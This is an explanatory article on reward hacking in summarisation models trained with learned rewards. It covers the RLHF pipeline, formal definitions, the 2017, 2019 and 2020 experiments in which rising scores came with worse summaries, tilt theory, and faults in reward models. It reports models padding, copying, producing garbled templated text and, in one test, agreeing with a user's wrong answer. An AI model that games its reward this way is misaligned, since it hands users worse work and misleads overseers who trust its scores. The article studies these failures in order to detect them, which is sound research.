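# Reward hacking in summarisation: how reward-model scores and judged quality diverge, and how to detect it

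## How a summariser is trained on a learned reward, and when that counts as reward hacking

Automatic summarisation uses a computer program to turn a long text into a short one that keeps its main content. The program is now usually a large language model, and developers often finish its training with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes summaries, each summary receives a score, and training makes high-scoring summaries more likely. Because no formula exists for a good summary, the score comes from a stand-in, commonly a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of summaries. Reward hacking occurs when this score goes up while the summaries get worse.

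Much of the method comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI project that trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Its procedure is still the clearest example of each step. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the same sequence as the basic pipeline for language models in general.

### The training pipeline

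The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A developer takes a language model that can already continue text and trains it on source texts paired with human-written summaries, so that those summaries become more probable. The resulting SFT model can write fluent summaries that are still not very good. Stiennon and colleagues point out that the training objective makes no distinction between inventing a fact and picking a different synonym, and that it trains the model to imitate careless human summaries as well as careful ones.

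Research on this topic often uses three datasets. TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") consists of Reddit posts with summaries added by the posters themselves. Stiennon and colleagues filtered about 3 million posts down to 123,169, keeping only those with summaries of 24–48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). CNN/DM pairs CNN and Daily Mail news articles with bullet-point highlights from the same sites, and XSum pairs news articles with one-sentence summaries.

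The CNN/DM highlights are weak references, so beating them is little evidence that a model summarises well. Labellers gave them an average of 5.54 out of 7, compared with 6.23 for summaries that copied the article's first three sentences. The researchers read the 20 cases in which labellers had favoured the copied sentences by three points or more, and found that the highlights left out a key point in 13 and contained information absent from the article in 10.

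After fine-tuning, a labeller reads a post and two summaries of it, then marks on a nine-point scale which summary is better and how confident they are in the choice. The team released 64,832 such comparisons. Two labellers who saw the same training pair agreed 72% of the time, so the labels are noisy even though the team trained its labellers, answered their questions and dismissed the weakest.

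The reward model is a copy of the SFT model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a source text x and a summary y. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two such numbers into a predicted preference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training then minimises this loss over all the labelled pairs, with y⁺ for the summary the labeller chose and y⁻ for the other:

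loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Suppose the reward model gives one summary 1.4 and another 0.4. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeller will choose the higher-scoring summary 73% of the time. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose that summary and 1.31 if they chose the other, in which case training narrows or reverses the gap.

Lambert stresses that only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 10 to every score for the same post changes no prediction. A reward of 3 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing where zero is. Stiennon and colleagues set zero at the average score of the human-written references. A reward of 3 then means that labellers should choose that summary over an average-scoring reference about 95% of the time, which can be tested.

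In the last step the SFT model becomes the policy, the model that reinforcement learning changes. It writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy to raise this penalised reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes summary y for text x, π_SFT(y|x) is the same probability under the frozen SFT model, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With β = 0.05, the value in the team's main runs, a summary A with a reward-model score of 2.0 and a log-ratio of 14 has a penalised reward of 2.0 − 0.7 = 1.3. Summary B scores only 1.7 but has a log-ratio of 4, so its penalised reward is higher, at 1.7 − 0.2 = 1.5. If β were halved, A would have the higher penalised reward, at 1.65 to B's 1.60.

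The average of that log-ratio over the policy's own summaries is the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the policy has moved from the SFT model. For the final 6.7-billion-parameter policy, it was 14 nats. In a 40-token summary, this makes each token on average about 1.4 times as probable as under the SFT model, and the whole summary about 1.2 million times as probable.

Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep summaries close to those the reward model saw in training. Lambert reports that it was still the most popular form of regularisation in 2026. The penalty measures only distance, so it penalises a change for the better as much as an equally large change for the worse.

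Best-of-n is a simpler way to use the same reward model. The SFT model writes n summaries of a post, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This changes no weights, but the selected summaries still diverge from the SFT model's usual output, with a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. That is 0.64 nats for 4 summaries, 3.2 for 64, and 6.6 for 2,048, the most the team tried. At equal average reward, labellers judged best-of-n and PPO summaries to be of similar quality, although PPO had a larger KL divergence from the SFT model. The same KL divergence can therefore correspond to different rewards, depending on the method.

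The pipeline works with moderate optimisation. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written TL;DR references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times that size.

### What a good summary is

The traditional automatic measure of summary quality is ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written reference. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, describes how researchers once used such overlap measures directly as the training reward and got clumsy text that scored well. ROUGE is also poor at telling good summaries apart. In tests by Stiennon and colleagues, it matched the labellers' choice on about 57% of pairs from SFT models, but only about 50%, the level of chance, on pairs from a policy trained on human feedback. It is also unreliable for judging separate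 aspects of quality. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) reports correlations with human scores from −0.37 to 0.18 for faithfulness and from −0.01 to 0.52 for conciseness, depending on the kind of text and the language.

People remain the standard. Increasingly an LLM judge, a language model with a prompt that asks it to score or compare summaries, does the work in their place. Both usually rate some version of four qualities:

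- Coverage is how much of the important information in the source the summary contains. Other authors call it completeness or informativeness.
- Accuracy, or faithfulness, is whether the source supports every statement in the summary.
- Coherence is how easily the summary reads on its own.
- Conciseness is conveying what matters without needless words.

In the OpenAI project, labellers rated coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality on separate seven-point scales, but they did not rate conciseness. The instructions for comparing summaries listed it fifth of six criteria, with the more important ones first. A reward model can learn little about brevity from these labels, and much of the brevity came from the 48-token limit instead.

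Coverage and conciseness conflict because every fact takes words. A summariser can nearly always cover more by writing more, or shorten a summary by leaving out something the reader needed. The OpenAI policies moved towards the longer end of what the limit allowed. When the team adjusted statistically for length, the preference for its 6.7-billion-parameter policy over the references fell by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%. The right balance depends on the reader, so labelling cannot identify a single correct length.

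An invented post makes the trade-off concrete:

> My flatmate and I have rented a flat together since last summer. Our lease says no pets, but in March she came home with a puppy. It has already chewed through a door frame. The landlord is inspecting the flat on Friday, and I could lose my half of the deposit, which is £450. She wants to hide the dog at her sister's for the day. I don't want to fall out with her. Should I tell the landlord before he comes?

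It has six key facts: the forbidden puppy, the damage, Friday's inspection, the deposit at risk, the plan to hide the dog, and the question.

| Version | Summary | Words | Key facts covered | Sentences with a key fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Flatmate got a puppy against our lease and it damaged the flat. Landlord inspects on Friday and my deposit is at risk. She wants to hide the dog. Should I tell the landlord first? | 34 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 |
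| Padded | I share a flat with my flatmate, and we have been living together for some time now. She got a puppy, which our lease does not allow, and it has damaged the flat. The landlord is inspecting the flat on Friday, and my deposit is at risk. She wants to hide the dog. This is a really difficult situation, and I do not know what to do. Should I tell the landlord first? Any advice would be greatly appreciated. | 79 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 7 |
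| Too thin | My flatmate got a puppy that our lease forbids. | 9 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 1 |

The last two columns use the definitions of completeness and conciseness from *DUALVIEW* (2026), a work on scoring text with language models. None of the three summaries contains an error, so a reward for accuracy alone would score them equally. A reward for coverage alone would give the sound and padded versions the same score, and a reward for conciseness, as defined here, would give the sound and too-thin versions the same score. This definition of conciseness also misses filler inside a sentence. Joining the padded version's three empty sentences to their neighbours with "and" would raise its conciseness score to 4 out of 4 without removing any padding.

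Other definitions of conciseness close part of that gap. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) uses a judge's rubric for CNN/DM summaries that lowers the conciseness score for redundancy and for brevity that omits necessary content. The nine-word summary would score badly on it. Two studies can therefore both report "conciseness" and score the same text differently.

### When a rising reward counts as hacking

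Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares a proxy reward, the score that training maximises, with a true reward, the thing the designer wants. Write J(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns. The two rewards form a hackable pair if there are policies π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

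Their example is a cleaning robot. The owner values three rooms equally, but the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. Cleaning the attic alone earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2, so the proxy ranks the worse plan higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies may mix their actions in any proportions, a pair of rewards is unhackable only when both rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. No real reward model will meet this standard. Nearly every proxy could therefore be hacked, but this leaves open whether a given training run went wrong.

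In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking relative to a starting policy, which for a summariser is the SFT model. To count as a sensible proxy, the proxy reward must correlate with the true reward on that policy's outputs. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy then produces a policy that earns less true reward than the starting policy. Mediocre results do not count as reward hacking if they still earn more true reward than the starting policy.

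Whether a change in a summariser's output counts as reward hacking depends on what the model wrote before training. Suppose a reward model gives a padded summary 1.6, a sound one 1.2 and a thin one 0.3, while readers rank the sound summary first, the padded one second and the thin one last. An SFT model that starts with thin summaries and learns to write padded ones has improved in both reward and readers' judgment. If it starts with sound summaries and learns to pad them, its reward rises while readers rank its output lower. This is reward hacking, even though the reward model and the final text are the same in both cases.

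The definition used by Laidlaw and colleagues leaves out a case that developers care about. Suppose readers prefer a policy's summaries to those of the SFT model 70% of the time midway through training but 60% at the end, while the proxy reward rises throughout. The policy is still better than the SFT model, but the second half of training made it worse. From here on, "reward hacking" has a broader sense that includes this case, in which the proxy reward rises while the quality it stands for falls. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) use the term in much the same way and list "reward gaming" and "specification gaming" among its near-synonyms.

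When the reward rises, judged quality, meaning quality according to people or models that play no part in the training, can rise, stay flat or fall. If it rises too, the training is working. If it falls, that is reward hacking, which happened in the OpenAI project once the team had optimised far enough.

A rising reward with flat quality is not yet evidence of reward hacking, but it doesn't rule hacking out. The policy may have picked up mannerisms that the reward model scores highly and readers ignore, which wastes effort but does no harm. Coverage may have gone up and conciseness down, so that an overall rating hides both changes. Or there may be too few comparisons to detect a fall in quality. With 200 comparisons at each point, a drop from 60% to 55% is only about one standard error of the difference.

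Overoptimisation is training past the point where judged quality peaks, while the proxy reward keeps rising. It is easy to confuse with overfitting, and Stiennon and colleagues write that optimisation against their reward model eventually "overfits". In Lambert's distinction, an overfitted policy does worse on new posts than on its training posts by the same measure, whereas an overoptimised policy earns a high reward even on new posts, but its summaries of them are worse by a different measure. Checking the reward on held-out posts, the usual guard against overfitting, will therefore not detect overoptimisation. The summaries of those posts must also be judged by something other than the reward model.

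That judge can be wrong too. In an earlier project by several of the same OpenAI researchers, labellers rated the model's summaries highly but the researchers thought them fairly poor, so the 2020 team put a lot of effort into training labellers. A single overall verdict can also mix fluency with content. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had people rate summaries by five models of early 2026 against human-written ones. The human summaries scored higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but two of the models scored higher on coherence. LLM judges also make errors. Gehrmann found that when prompted language models judged whether an article supports its summary, their verdicts correlated with human ones at 0.50 at best, compared with 0.59 for an older model trained specifically for that task.

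Gehrmann argues that reward models and evaluation metrics are the same kind of tool, since both take a text and output a score. If the reward model and the judge both give padded summaries higher scores, both scores will rise as the summaries get longer and less informative, and the training run will appear successful.

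## What human readers preferred as optimisation went on

An early case of reward hacking in summarisation involved no reward model. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a news summariser on CNN/DM with ROUGE-L as the reward. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that a summary and its reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed. They first trained the model on reference summaries, then trained one version further to maximise ROUGE-L alone and another to maximise a weighted mixture of ROUGE-L and the original supervised objective.

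Raters hired on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then judged summaries of 100 test articles. Five raters per article saw the article, the reference and the models' summaries side by side, without knowing which summary was which. They scored every summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the article's important parts.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
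|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Supervised, then ROUGE-L alone | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Supervised, then the mixture | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE-L alone raised ROUGE-L by 3.6 points and lowered readability by 2.6. The policy started as the supervised model, so readers rated it below its starting point, which is reward hacking even in the strict sense. Its most common fault was a string of broken-off sentences at the end. One summary of a motor-racing report ends with "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." That summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the supervised model's summary of the same article. Stray names and numbers can match words in the reference, and ROUGE does not penalise sentences without verbs. Training on ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, produced summaries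 that almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

The mixture scored 2.2 ROUGE-L points lower than pure reward training, but readers rated it highest on both scales. Its supervised term works much like the KL penalty in later work, since both penalise the policy for moving away from the kind of text it learned from people. Other researchers soon learned from this result. Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, used a mixed objective in all their reinforcement-learning experiments to keep the summaries readable. Chen and Bansal (2018), in *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, left the pure ROUGE policy out of their table of scores because its summaries were so hard to read.

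### Replacing ROUGE with a learned reward

In Chen and Bansal's system, reinforcement learning only chooses which sentences to extract. A separately trained model rewrites them, so a bad reward can't ruin the grammar. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) used this system in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* to test how much the choice of reward mattered.

ROUGE-L had a rank correlation of only 0.27 with existing human ratings of 2,500 summaries of CNN/DM articles. Raters judged 39% of the summaries with good ROUGE-L scores to be good. A reward model trained on the same ratings, which takes only the article and the summary as input, without a reference summary, had a correlation of about 0.5 with ratings held back from training.

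They then trained Chen and Bansal's sentence extractor on this reward instead of ROUGE, capping summaries at the original system's usual length. Three people rated both versions' summaries of 20 articles on a scale from 1 to 3. The ROUGE version averaged 1.75 and the learned-reward version 2.20. The learned-reward summary was rated higher for 15 articles and the ROUGE summary for 3. Part of the difference was due to repetition, as six of the ROUGE version's summaries contained redundant sentences, compared with two from the learned-reward version. ROUGE-1 fell from 40.9 to 39.2 with the learned reward, so a developer who judged by ROUGE would have kept the version that readers liked less.

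The gain is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0057), but its size is uncertain because the experiment used only 20 articles and three raters. Böhm and colleagues also compared two finished policies and did not test what happens when a policy is optimised further against the same reward. A correlation of 0.5 leaves many errors that training could exploit.

### When the labellers liked copying

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a pretrained language model, to write summaries that people preferred. Labellers hired through Scale AI saw four summaries of a text and picked the best. The main policies used 60,000 of these choices. Throughout training, the team collected labels on summaries from the current policy and retrained the reward model 19 times.

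Labellers preferred the policy's summaries to the human-written references 96% of the time on TL;DR and 84% of the time on CNN/DM, even though the policy had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The table below compares the amount of copying with the number of summaries that the researchers themselves judged accurate in samples of 30.

| Model | Sentences copied, TL;DR | Sentences copied, CNN/DM | Accurate, TL;DR | Accurate, CNN/DM |
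|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised, then human feedback | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Human feedback only | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The policy copied selectively. It opened 28% of TL;DR summaries with the first three words of the post, but only 0.2% when the post began with "hi" or a similar preamble. This is weak evidence that the reward model could recognise unimportant text, because GPT-2 already skipped such openings before any fine-tuning.

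The researchers disagreed with the labellers about the references, writing in OpenAI's post about the project, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), that the references were accurate and captured the overall message better. The labellers' instructions were to look for summaries that accurately state the important points and to mark down information absent from the text, with no mention of copying. A labeller must read the whole text carefully to judge whether a summary has the important points, but can spot a copied sentence in seconds, and copied sentences are nearly always true. The team concluded that labellers who wanted to work quickly had followed a simple rule: "if the summary copies, then select it."

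The labellers also preferred copied text when no reward model was involved. On TL;DR they preferred the first three sentences of the post to the human-written reference 97% of the time. In 80% of comparisons, they preferred the copying policy to the one that started from supervised training, which copied far less. A reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would still have given copied summaries high scores, and more labels of the same kind would only have made its predictions more reliable. The procedure already included collecting fresh labels on the policy's latest output, a common remedy for a reward model that is out of date with the policy.

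The agreement rates also suggest that the problem lay in the labels. When two of the researchers each picked one of four TL;DR summaries, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Ziegler and colleagues report the agreement between a researcher and a labeller as 46% in one place and 38% in another. By either figure, researchers and labellers disagreed more than half the time.

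Some of the labellers' preferences were reasonable, since the more carefully trained labellers of the 2020 project also preferred the opening sentences of CNN/DM articles to the flawed highlights. On TL;DR, however, the 2020 labellers rated simple extracts poorly, so the Reddit results are the clearer case of bad labels. The 2019 experiment shows that the people who supply the training labels can be poor judges of the result, and Ziegler and colleagues themselves call such an evaluation "perilous". It does not show quality falling as reward rises, because there is no sign that the 2019 policy was worse than the GPT-2 it started from, and by the researchers' accuracy counts it was much better.

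### The overoptimisation curve of 2020

Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2019 project, changed how they collected labels. They sent comparisons out in large batches between rounds of training and paid about 80 contractors by the hour, which gave the contractors less reason to rush. In a check on summaries from the smaller SFT model, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The labellers' preferences were therefore a fair guide to what the researchers wanted.

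Moderate training against the new reward model improved the summaries. Labellers gave the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the SFT model of the same size and 23% for the human-written references. The team then asked how far they could optimise before the reward stopped being useful.

A range of policies was trained with PPO against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, each with a different KL penalty coefficient β. The KL divergence was 3.8 nats with β at 0.10, 9.4 at 0.07 and 19.0 at 0.05, so halving the penalty made the divergence five times as large. The most extreme policy reached about 250 nats.

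Labellers compared each policy's summaries with the human-written references for the same posts. The actual preference is the share of these comparisons that the policy won. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the reward model's scores into a predicted preference, which can be compared with the actual one.

Under light optimisation, labellers preferred the summaries more often, as the reward model predicted. With further optimisation, actual preference fell behind the prediction, then peaked and declined while predicted preference kept rising. Under the heaviest optimisation, reward and preference were anti-correlated, so summaries with higher rewards tended to be worse. Lambert's textbook still uses this pattern to introduce overoptimisation.

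Some invented figures show how these stages differ:

| Policy | Average reward | Predicted preference over references | Actual preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 55% | 52% |
| B | 0.6 | 65% | 60% |
| C | 1.5 | 82% | 55% |
| D | 3.0 | 95% | 20% |

The reward model already overestimates human preference for policies A and B, but it ranks them correctly, and training from A to B improves the summaries. From B onwards the ranking is reversed, so a developer who keeps the policy with the highest reward will choose D, the worst of the four. To show overoptimisation, the developer therefore needs human comparisons at several points during training that show actual preference falling, not just a gap between predicted and actual preference.

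OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a post about the same project, reports that the best samples, those at the peak, had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the human-written references. Beyond that level, the policy's summaries scored higher than almost all the human summaries in the dataset, so the reward model had few examples of that kind to learn from.

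### What the overoptimised summaries looked like

At a divergence of 250 nats, each token in a 48-token summary, the longest the task allows, is on average about 180 times as probable under the policy as under the SFT model. For the team's final policy, at 14 nats, the factor was well under 2.

In one of the posts, an athletic man of 28 who has always wanted to do gymnastics asks whether he has left it too late. The overoptimised summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". It then mentions harm to his fitness and academic progress, and ends with a string of swear words and "pls". It leaves out the man's question and adds stubbornness and academic harm that are not in the post, so it fails on coverage and accuracy as well as style.

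Stiennon and colleagues published eight such summaries, which all follow the same template. Somebody behaves badly, usually "stubbornly", and a row of question marks follows. The behaviour is "negatively effecting" something, and the writer swears and pleads for help or change. The policy wrote this way about a broken fridge, a secretive girlfriend and a flatmate who pockets someone else's rent. The researchers note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post, and most of them do. The policy still responded to the source, but it had learned phrases that raised the reward for almost any post, and it attached them to whatever the post was about.

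The reason these phrases scored so well is uncertain. Many of the Reddit posters complain about somebody and ask for advice, and in the team's separate tests the smaller reward model often scored a summary higher with "What should I do?" added at the end. The misspellings are harder to explain.

A few of this policy's summaries are enough to show the problem, so nobody would release it. Policies just past the peak are a greater practical worry because their summaries can still be fluent and plausible while losing more comparisons than an earlier checkpoint's.

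### ROUGE under the same pressure

The team also used best-of-n to compare its reward models with ROUGE as optimisation targets. Best-of-n depends only on how a metric ranks the candidates, so the scale of the scores doesn't matter. It also has no β to tune, so a poor result can't be due to badly chosen training settings.

Stiennon and colleagues drew up to 2,048 summaries per post from the 1.3-billion-parameter SFT model and kept the one that scored highest on ROUGE or on one of three reward models: the final ones with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and an earlier one trained on about three-quarters as much data. When they selected by ROUGE, labellers' preference for the chosen summaries peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models, and then declined much faster. This happened even though ROUGE compares each sample with the poster's own summary, which the reward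 models do not see.

This was mild optimisation compared with the PPO experiment. The best of 2,048 samples is only 6.6 nats from the SFT model, and reaching 250 nats would take about 10^109 samples. The best-of-n curves therefore cover only the early part of the range that PPO can reach.

ROUGE's agreement with labellers fell from about 57% on the SFT models' summaries to 50% on the trained policy's, partly because the comparisons got harder. Two labellers agreed 71% of the time on pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter SFT model, but only 60% of the time, give or take 6 points, on pairs from the trained policy. The reward model's agreement with labellers also fell, from 70% to 62%, so on the trained policy's summaries it still predicted a labeller's choice about as well as a second labeller did. ROUGE did no better than chance on those summaries, so a team using it as an outside check on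 a similar policy will learn almost nothing about which summaries people prefer.

### How far the 2020 result reaches

People who compared the summaries chose the overoptimised ones less often. These judges came from the same workforce that had labelled the training data. That overlap was the weakness of the 2019 evaluation, but it is closer to a strength for the 2020 curve, because the reward model was trained to predict these labellers' choices. Under strong optimisation its predictions failed for the same group of people, so disagreement between labellers and researchers cannot explain the gap between the predicted and actual preference curves.

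The location of the peak is much less informative, because the curve comes from a handful of policies and one reward model, an early version that the team later replaced with one trained on more data. The peak could be elsewhere for another reward model or policy size, so the curve does not show whether the final policy, at 14 nats, had passed its own peak.

The study was also narrow, using models from 2020 to summarise Reddit posts in at most 48 tokens. That limit left little room for padding, which a policy free to write several paragraphs could use to raise its reward. Labellers gave a single verdict on each pair of summaries, so the curve doesn't show whether accuracy, coverage or conciseness declined first.

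Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the TL;DR pipeline with openly available Pythia models and again found that quality improved with model size. Their 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter policies outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter policy. This supports the finding that moderate training on a learned reward helps. It is unclear whether anyone has since repeated the full range of KL penalties with human readers. Doing so would take a lot of labellers' time, because every additional policy on the curve needs a new set of human comparisons. The 2020 training labels alone took thousands of hours.

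## Theory: why training finds the errors of a reward model

OpenAI's SFT model hardly ever wrote misspelt pleas about stubborn flatmates. The reward model gave such text high scores, which did no harm while the text was rare, but training made it common in the policy that started from the SFT model. For an ideal training algorithm, a short formula gives how often the trained policy writes such text.

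### How training multiplies overrated summaries

Suppose a developer trains a policy μ on a reward f, with a penalty on its KL divergence from the SFT model π. The quantity to maximise is

E_μ[f] − (1/β) KL(μ ‖ π)

where E_μ[f] is the average reward of the policy's summaries. Here β is the optimisation pressure. It is the inverse of the penalty weight, which had the same symbol in the account of the OpenAI project, so that project's penalty weight of 0.05 corresponds to a pressure of 20.

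Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, and Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, both build on the one policy that maximises this quantity:

π_f(y|x) = π(y|x) e^(βf(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the average of e^(βf) over the SFT model's summaries of x, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1. Statisticians call the resulting policy, π_f, an exponential tilt of π. It maximises the quantity above because that quantity equals (log Z − KL(μ ‖ π_f)) / β. Z does not depend on the policy μ, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the quantity is largest when μ equals π_f and the divergence is zero.

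If the reward model scores one summary d points above another, training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by e^(βd). Here too only differences between scores matter, because Z cancels any constant added to every score for a post. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the same point about best-of-n, where a reward model that is wrong by a constant still ranks every output correctly. But doubling every score has the same effect as doubling the pressure β.

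Suppose 99% of an SFT model's summaries are sound and 1% are bad, and the reward model scores every sound summary 0 and every bad one 2.

| Pressure β | Odds of a bad summary multiplied by | Share of bad summaries | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 0.02 | 0 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 7% | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 55 | 36% | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 403 | 80% | 1.61 | 3.2 |

Testing on ordinary samples would barely have revealed the problem. Someone who reads 50 of the SFT model's summaries has a 61% chance of finding no bad ones. Only about 2% of random pairs contain one sound and one bad summary, so a reward model that gets every such pair wrong loses at most about 2 points of accuracy. Because two labellers agree 72% of the time, detecting a difference of that size would require a very large test set.

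Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact expression for the quality lost by training on a reward model instead of the true reward. The reward model's error enters this expression as e^(β × error), and they describe the loss as growing exponentially with the error and the pressure. The table shows that this growth slows once bad summaries make up most of the output.

Dandapanthula and colleagues did the same calculation with a real model's probabilities. A language model answered trivia questions after the user said they believed a wrong answer, and it could choose only between the correct answer and the user's. It chose the user's answer 3.1% of the time. An LLM judge, prompted to reward agreement with the user, supplied the reward. Tilting the probabilities by the judge's scores at a pressure of 4 raised the error rate to 37.7%. Ordinary samples rarely contain the overrated answers,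 so the team proposes envelope sampling, a way of choosing rarer outputs for labelling.

The formula assumes that training reaches the exact maximum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested how close real methods come, using a one-billion-parameter Pythia model that summarises TL;DR posts. They used up to 10,000 SFT summaries per post to calculate the highest average reward possible at each KL divergence. Best-of-n came close to this limit throughout. PPO and two newer training methods, GRPO and DPO, fell well below it. The tilt therefore describes best-of-n well but a trained policy only roughly. In the example, best-of-64 returns a bad summary whenever any of the 64 candidates is bad, which happens 47% of the time.

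The theory does not give reliable percentages for a real PPO run. At a pressure of 20, the theory predicts that a bad summary needs an advantage of only 0.35 points, equivalent to a predicted preference of 59%, to go from 1% of the output to 92%. But the OpenAI team trained its main policies at that setting, and labellers liked the results. Either the reward model had few such errors that PPO could reach, or PPO stopped well short of the maximum, and probably both are true.

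### Where the errors come from

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, trace overrated outputs to three faults in the reward model's training data. They demonstrate all three on Sudoku, where a program can check the answer, and two of them on real language tasks. In the Sudoku experiments, a small text generator receives the start of a grid and writes the rest. The reward is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the finished grid is valid.

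Very few systematically mislabelled examples are enough to do damage. In a dataset of a million labelled grids, the researchers labelled 500 invalid ones as valid. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid in the data did. The classifier classified 99.3% of held-out grids correctly, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid test grids that ended in 7. After reward training, about 85% of the generator's grids ended in 7. Fewer than 15% were valid, although the average reward suggested that about 85% were. When a generator was trained only to imitate the examples labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, 74.7% of its grids were valid.

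In summarisation, the labellers in 2019 who chose whichever summary copied the source made a systematic error on a far larger scale than in the Sudoku case. A closer parallel would be labellers who know no medicine and approve any technical-sounding summary of a health post. Such posts might be a tiny part of the data, in which case these errors would barely lower the reward model's overall accuracy.

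Reward models also learn features that accompany quality without causing it. Pang and colleagues trained a Chinese-to-English translator on a reward model that predicted, word by word, whether an expert would mark an error. Experts had marked 98.3% of the ellipses in the data as free of errors. The translator learned to put an ellipsis in more than three-quarters of its sentences, and its BLEU score, a measure of overlap with reference translations, fell from 23.1 to at most 21.0. In another run, the reward model overrated the word "conduct", and the translator turned countries that had reported evidence of a virus into countries "able to conduct the evidence". Something similar probably happened with TL;DR, where ending a summary with "What should I do?" often raised its score from OpenAI's smaller reward model. Good summaries often end that way, so a reward model can learn to reward the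 question even when the post doesn't ask one.

A reward model is also unreliable on inputs unlike its training data. Pang and colleagues found evidence of this in a real summariser. Its task, AgreeSum, was to write a summary faithful to every article in a group, and its reward came from a classifier that predicted whether an article supports a summary. The classifier was right 79% of the time on held-out examples, but its training data contained no summary shorter than 7 tokens. After reward training, more than 90% of the summariser's outputs had 2 tokens or fewer.

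The AgreeSum classifier may have been correct, since a two-word summary can hardly contradict an article. The reward did not measure coverage at all. This omission was not apparent with summaries of normal length, because they always covered some of the article.

The experiments show that these failures can happen, but not how often. The models were small, and the researchers built the Sudoku data to provoke the failure. However, the training included a KL penalty, and in some of the language tasks even a strong penalty did not remove the faults.

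Even if every label were correct, the training data would be compatible with many reward models, which agree on familiar summaries and disagree elsewhere. Researchers call this underspecification. For example, two reward models trained on the same TL;DR comparisons from different random starting points might rely on different features. One might rely on whether a summary states the poster's problem, and the other on how many people and places it names. In the SFT model's summaries these features occur together, so both reward models predict labellers' choices equally well. But a policy that just strings names together would get a low score from the first and a high score from the second.

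Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models that performed alike on familiar data gave very different rewards once a policy had trained against one of them. Training a policy against one reward model could even fail to raise its score from another that had learned from the same data. Held-out accuracy, the usual basis for choosing a reward model, cannot distinguish such models.

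### A correlation that training breaks

A reward model with any of these faults can still look good on the SFT model's summaries. The definition of reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues allows for this, since it requires only a positive correlation between the proxy reward f and the true quality q on those summaries:

ρ = E_π[(f − f̄)(q − q̄)] / (σ_f σ_q) > 0

where f̄ and q̄ are the averages, and σ_f and σ_q the standard deviations, over outputs of the SFT model π.

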